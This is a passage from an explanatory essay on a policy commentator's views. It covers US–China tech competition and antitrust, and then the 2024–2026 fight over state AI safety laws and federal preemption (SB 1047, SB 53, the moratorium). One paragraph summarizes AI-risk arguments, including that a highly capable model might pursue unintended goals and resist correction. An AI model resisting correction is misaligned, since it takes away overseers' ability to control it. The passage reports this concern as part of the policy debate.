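China also has export controls, and in October 2025 it added five rare earth elements to its list. Two months later, Swarztrauber interviewed Farrell Gregory of FAI and Joseph Krause, whose company Radical AI uses AI to develop new materials. China produces about 60 percent of the world's critical minerals and refines more than 80 percent. These minerals are used in electric vehicles and fighter jets, and AI data centers have increased demand for them.

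Krause argued that new mines would not be enough, because American manufacturers still use alloys that are many decades old. He wants to start with the properties the military needs and work backward to materials that China doesn't control. Developing a new material usually takes 10 to 20 years and more than $100 million. Krause, who sells AI laboratory services for this work, says such laboratories can do it much faster. Gregory thought no single policy could cover all 60 minerals on the government's list, since their markets range from $8 billion a year for rare earths to $250 billion for copper. He described a shift from general tax credits to individual deals, such as the government's $400 million stake in the mining company MP Materials.

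Swarztrauber asked the two men what policymakers could do, including through government funding and partnerships with companies. His testimony on wafers was based on the same fear of Chinese dominance, but he had proposed tariffs and purchasing preferences, not public ownership.

He gave his own opinion more directly the next day in *The US must beat China in the wireless spectrum race* (2025), published in the Washington Examiner. Cellular companies wanted the FCC to reconsider its 2020 decision to open the 6 GHz band, a set of radio frequencies, to Wi-Fi. Swarztrauber argued that exclusive cellular licenses would help Huawei, the Chinese company that leads in cellular equipment, while Wi-Fi favors American manufacturers. This argument is stronger for countries that still buy from Huawei than for the United States, which he says already considers the company an "unacceptable risk." His case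 for keeping the American rule therefore depends partly on other governments following it.

He also blames the European Union's "overreaching AI act," among other policies, for driving away investment, but he doesn't say which parts of the law go too far. He signed the op-ed as principal of his consulting firm, without mentioning FAI or any clients.

### Does America need its largest companies?

If breaking up Google would help Huawei, people who distrust both companies have to decide which worries them more. Slater rejects that choice because she thinks antitrust enforcement makes America more competitive.

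ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China*, written while Khan led the FTC, argues that the United States needs large technology companies to compete with China. China subsidizes its companies heavily. ITIF expects budget deficits to keep the United States from doing the same, so it argues that private companies must pay for the research. In 2021 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple together spent more on research and development than the top 81 Chinese-owned companies combined. ITIF also blames past antitrust cases for helping foreign rivals. The Justice Department made RCA, once the world's largest consumer electronics company, give away its patents, and Japanese manufacturers used them to overtake it. ITIF (2025) again urged policymakers to consider what the largest companies contribute before trying to break them up.

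Michael Ellis and Kara Frederick (2022) answered this kind of argument in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They deny that American companies resemble China's national champions, which take direction and money from the Communist Party. Apple assembles almost all its iPhones in China and moved Chinese users' data to servers there. Google opened an AI laboratory in Beijing but withdrew from a Pentagon AI project in 2018. Ellis and Frederick expect more from newer companies such as Anduril and Shield AI, which build weapons and autonomous aircraft.

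They also draw on the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate because a new product may replace its existing sales. As an example, they cite AT&T, where an engineer built a telephone answering machine in the 1930s, but managers suppressed it for more than 20 years for fear that people would make fewer calls.

ITIF also cites AT&T, blaming its breakup for the decline of Bell Labs, the company's research laboratory. Both accounts can be true, since the monopoly paid for research that few competitors could have afforded and also suppressed an invention that threatened its income. The RCA case is weaker support for large companies than it looks, because the damage came from making patents free to everyone, and a court could break up a company without ordering that. Heritage's Apple example has a similar problem, because forcing Apple to open its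 app store would not move its factories out of China. AI doesn't fit either account neatly. Google is one of the leading developers, but so are OpenAI and Anthropic, startups that grew with money and computing power from larger technology companies.

Some on the left also make the case for competition. In *Digital Competition With China Starts With Competition at Home* (2020), Tom Wheeler, whose broadband rules Swarztrauber fought, accused the dominant American companies of protecting their position at home by embracing China's policy of favoring a few champions. According to a scholarly essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, concentration also leaves the government dependent on a few contractors and diverts public money from research to monopoly profits. Swarztrauber and Hogg make a similar complaint about federal software.

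Swarztrauber has not said whether breaking up Google would help or hurt the United States against China. In his testimony, he asked for help for a whole industry rather than a chosen company. But he does not assume that what is good for a powerful American business is good for the country. In the *Washington Examiner*, he wrote that the cellular industry's trade group had every right to serve its members, but that its position "undermines U.S. interests."

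## AI risk, state AI laws and federal preemption, 2024 to 2026

On August 1, 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Swarztrauber's podcast, The Dynamist, covered "doomerism," a dismissive name for the fear that AI could wipe out humanity. The questions listed for the episode, *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2023), include whether this fear came from science fiction or from "a concerted PR effort to frame the conversation." Swarztrauber and his guests also discussed how the fear affected the debate over regulation and which good uses of AI got too little attention.

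The guests were Perry Metzger, who ran an AI startup and founded a group called Alliance for the Future, and Jon Askonas, a politics professor and senior fellow at FAI. The description doesn't summarize either man's arguments, but Metzger's group later campaigned against California's first big AI safety bill, which shows where he stood on regulation.

The description also mentions commentators who were ready to bomb data centers. That March, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce an international ban on the largest training runs.

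Developers train AI models instead of programming them line by line, so they can't be sure what goals a model has picked up. A system much more capable than people might pursue the wrong goals and resist correction, and competition pushes companies and governments to deploy such systems before anyone knows how to prevent this. People could also misuse a system that works as intended. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They expect rival states to sabotage any country that seems close to dominating the technology, and compare the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence.

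In March 2025, Swarztrauber interviewed Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, alongside FAI's Sam Hammond. The episode description, as reproduced in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Dynamist*, is more even-handed than the 2023 one. It presents "doomers" as techno-optimists' label for their opponents, and notes that AI executives are also accused of exaggerating what their products can do. The description is written in the first person ("Joining me to explore these questions"), so the framing is probably Swarztrauber's own. He asked whether the profit motive was compatible with safety and whether the United States and China could still de-escalate.

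The suspicion that warnings about AI are a PR campaign has persisted. In September 2026, the investor David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated," according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Companies may well benefit from such fears, but that doesn't affect whether a model can help someone make a virus.

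### California's first attempt

SB 1047, introduced in California in February 2024, was the first AI safety bill to set off a national fight. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. An early version required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which lawmakers later softened to "reasonable care."

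Swarztrauber discussed the bill that May with two critics, Brian Chau of Alliance for the Future and Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. The episode page linked to a rebuttal by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, but no supporter of the bill was on the show. Nathan Calvin, a supporter, told 80,000 Hours that critics were wrong to treat liability as something new. He argued that software companies had come to think nobody could sue them, but that the common law has no exemption for harm caused by a computer.

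Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, objecting that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that developers of extremely powerful AI now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Swarztrauber brought Ball back a few days later, with Hammond, to discuss who had won and why. The alliances were unusual. Elon Musk supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi, Google and OpenAI opposed it. Opponents had warned that the bill's costs would favor established companies, but Google and OpenAI were among the companies that supposedly stood to gain.

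Swarztrauber has also explored a possible way around this argument. In Fathom's *Can AI Be Privately Regulated w/ Andrew Freedman*, he and Freedman, Fathom's co-founder and formerly Colorado's first marijuana coordinator, discussed private governance, in which expert bodies outside government would set standards and check whether developers meet them. The description calls safety versus innovation a possible "false binary" but does not indicate whether Swarztrauber found private governance convincing.

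### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. In the wording quoted by Lawfare, "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" that regulates AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that this is express preemption, because Congress states outright which laws it is displacing. Laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud statutes, would have stayed in force.

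Congress can stop states from regulating something without regulating it itself, which the FCC could not do in the *Mozilla* case. Congress did this for airlines in 1978, but it blocked only state laws on "rates, routes, or services." The Institute for Law & AI points out that an airline law as broad as the moratorium would have blocked every state law regulating airplanes.

Senate Republicans wanted to pass the package through budget reconciliation, which takes a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Everything in such a bill has to affect the budget, and a plain ban on state laws does not. Senator Ted Cruz therefore made the ban a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian approved the change. Cruz argued that conflicting state laws would hold American companies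 back against China.

Swarztrauber has not published an opinion on the plan to use subsidies as leverage over states, but in their FCC filing he and Luke Hogg had complained about states using subsidy rules as leverage.

Democrats, child safety groups and much of the right, including Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley, opposed the federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against it, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). At the Heritage Foundation, Cochrane objected in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (2025) that Congress would sideline the states just as AI was starting to upend American society.

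Cruz's best chance was a deal with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state whose musicians worry about AI copies of their voices. They agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on people's rights to their name, voice and likeness. But the exemption excluded laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics thought companies would use that phrase to challenge nearly all of them. Blackburn withdrew from the deal at the last moment. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

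*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote "a clear rejection" of the idea. It was less clear than the result suggests, because supporters no longer had the votes once Blackburn withdrew her support, and Cruz himself voted to strip out the provision. The Foundation for American Innovation has described the outcome both ways. In July it called the defeat "resounding," but by November it said the ban had come "close."

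On July 9, Swarztrauber discussed the defeat with Hogg and James Wallner, FAI's vice president for policy. They asked where the fight for a national standard would go next and whether the alliance between the technology industry and the Trump administration would last. The description of their discussion includes Cruz's reasoning, a list of his opponents, and the conclusion that many conservatives were unwilling to override the states to help American technology companies compete. It doesn't attribute that conclusion, or any view of the moratorium, to any of the three men.

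### SB 53 and Little Tech

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model.

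In October 2025 Swarztrauber interviewed Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy, who run AI policy and legal affairs at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They argued that exempting "Little Tech," meaning startups and smaller companies, does not work because lawmakers use the wrong measures, such as computing power and training cost, to decide which companies are exempt. They would regulate harmful uses of AI, not its development.

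SB 53 requires little of most startups. A company that builds on someone else's frontier model is not covered unless its own use of computing power meets the law's threshold. A startup that trains a frontier model but has less than $500 million in annual revenue does not have to publish a full safety plan, though it must still publish a shorter report on the model, disclose serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

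Perault and Ramaswamy have a better point about the measures. Computing power shows how much went into a model, not what the model can do, and a fixed threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. SB 53 partly allows for this by having a state agency recommend updates every year. Lawmakers could also resolve the complaint by setting better thresholds, without giving up on regulating development.

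Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI and xAI as well as startups, so it stands to gain financially if large developers escape regulation too. It helps fund Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates opposed to strict state AI laws. CSIS's *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation* (2026) includes a discussion of the firm's move into politics.

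The firm also makes a constitutional argument. According to a16z's *Who Regulates AI*, states may police fraud and other harmful uses within their borders, but rules about how companies build models belong to Congress, because one large state could otherwise set policy for the whole country. The Supreme Court has not been very receptive to such arguments. In 2023 it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states.

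"Little Tech" can also mean a position closer to Swarztrauber's own record. The description of his January 2025 interview with Garry Tan of the startup investor Y Combinator presented startups as caught between regulatory costs and "Big Tech copycats." That version of the cause is compatible with antitrust enforcement, which Swarztrauber supported in the Slater letter.

In 2017, Swarztrauber proposed that broadband regulators should act on actual harm, an approach that resembles regulating the use of AI rather than its development. He was discussing slow video streams, while AI safety advocates argue that the first serious harm from AI could be too large to fix afterward. He has not said whether his rule would still hold in that case.

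### Dean Ball and the federal standard

By November 2025, Representative Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to revive the ban on state AI regulation by adding it to the annual defense bill. President Trump backed the push the day after the news broke, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). This time, supporters promised to pair the ban with some federal rules on AI safety and child protection.

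Swarztrauber discussed the plan with Ball on November 24 in *Trump Calls for Federal AI Standard w/Dean Ball* (Ball and Swarztrauber, 2025). Since their SB 1047 episodes, Ball had been the main drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan and become a senior fellow at FAI. They discussed whether Congress could do more than tell states what they can't do, and whether the promised safeguards would win over skeptics. The summary doesn't give either man's answers.

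Ball's general outlook is better documented. Two months earlier he had told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he took seriously the possibility of superintelligence arriving soon, but thought most proposals for governing it were premature. He preferred layers of technical defenses and private governance. He therefore doesn't fit neatly into the 2023 episode's division of the debate into doomers and everyone else.

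The Institute for Law & AI thought the ban was unlikely to pass as part of the defense bill, and Congress passed the bill without it. Ball has since left FAI to build a policy team at OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now works for a company that a federal standard would cover.

### What each plan would do to SB 53

Under the House text, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035. The law applies only to AI developers, so the exception for general laws would not have covered it. It would not have mattered that Newsom signed it after the moratorium's start date. Companies could still have published safety plans voluntarily. If a company lied in one, the state might have been able to sue under its ordinary fraud laws.

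The five-year compromise made the ban a condition of new broadband money, so California would have had to either turn the money down or suspend SB 53 until about 2030. The exemptions for child safety and likeness rights would not have covered SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk. Some critics feared that the wording also put much larger existing broadband grants at risk, which would have made refusal far more expensive.

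The effect of a federal standard on SB 53 would depend on whether Congress sets a minimum or a maximum. A minimum would leave SB 53 in place and let California require more, while a maximum would replace it, leaving the public with whatever reports and incident disclosures the federal law required. If those requirements matched California's, large developers would do much the same work, but a federal agency would enforce the rules and California could no longer tighten them.

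### The case against preemption, and the reply

Critics mainly object that preemption removes existing protections in exchange for ones that may never arrive. The moratorium was easy to criticize on these grounds because it came with no federal replacement, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out. *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, in The Daily Signal, compares relying on general laws to punishing reckless drivers without speed limits or seatbelt rules, and says this leaves "no clear, enforceable safety standards before harm occurs."

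Supporters reply that an AI model is a national product, and that a developer can't sensibly build it to 50 different specifications. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* makes the argument specifically about state rules on how models are designed and how they perform. Longe and Barkley (2025), in *AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership*, wrote more bluntly that 260 state legislators and 40 attorneys general were "protecting turf" when they came out against preemption.

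The reply is strongest for rules about training and testing, where one state's requirements can affect users everywhere, though even these conflicts have been manageable so far. New York's AI safety law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. The reply is a much weaker justification for blocking a state's rules on matters such as how landlords use AI to screen tenants.

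Carnegie suggests that universal preemption is unnecessary for now and that Congress should start with national security risks, perhaps followed by transparency. This would eventually put much of what SB 53 covers under federal law and leave states free to experiment in other areas.

### Preemption in 2026

Without waiting for Congress, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relies on pressure. The Justice Department set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department began reviewing laws it might consider too burdensome, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). The order also threatened states' federal funding. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) adds that the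 White House directly pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah.

In March 2026 the White House gave Congress a framework for a law that would stop states from enforcing their own AI safety and discrimination rules. Technology companies and investors praised it, while state lawmakers in New York, California and Colorado objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Blackburn, who had blocked the moratorium, released the first bill text for a federal framework, including provisions on child safety, platform liability and intellectual property.

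In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026), who works at Swarztrauber's former employer TechFreedom, welcomed the attempt at a deal but doubted that compromise alone would be enough.

States considered 1,208 AI bills in 2025, enacted 145 of them, and kept legislating in 2026. The Framework (2026) reported that on June 30, 2026, California passed a law requiring public-school staff to be human, and New Jersey banned algorithmic rent-setting. The next day the Federal Trade Commission warned states to back off. The California law does not affect how anyone trains a model, but supporters of preemption cite the number of state laws as evidence of a patchwork.

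Republicans remain divided. In July 2026, Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards, announced a $15 million campaign to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) wrote that the White House framework "represents real progress." His article appears in FAI's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026), which lists dozens of papers, articles and interviews by FAI staff, many of them on AI. The update does not mention Swarztrauber or *The Dynamist*, and it announces a new weekly technology podcast with a different host. Swarztrauber does not appear to have taken a public position on the executive order, the framework or any of the bills.
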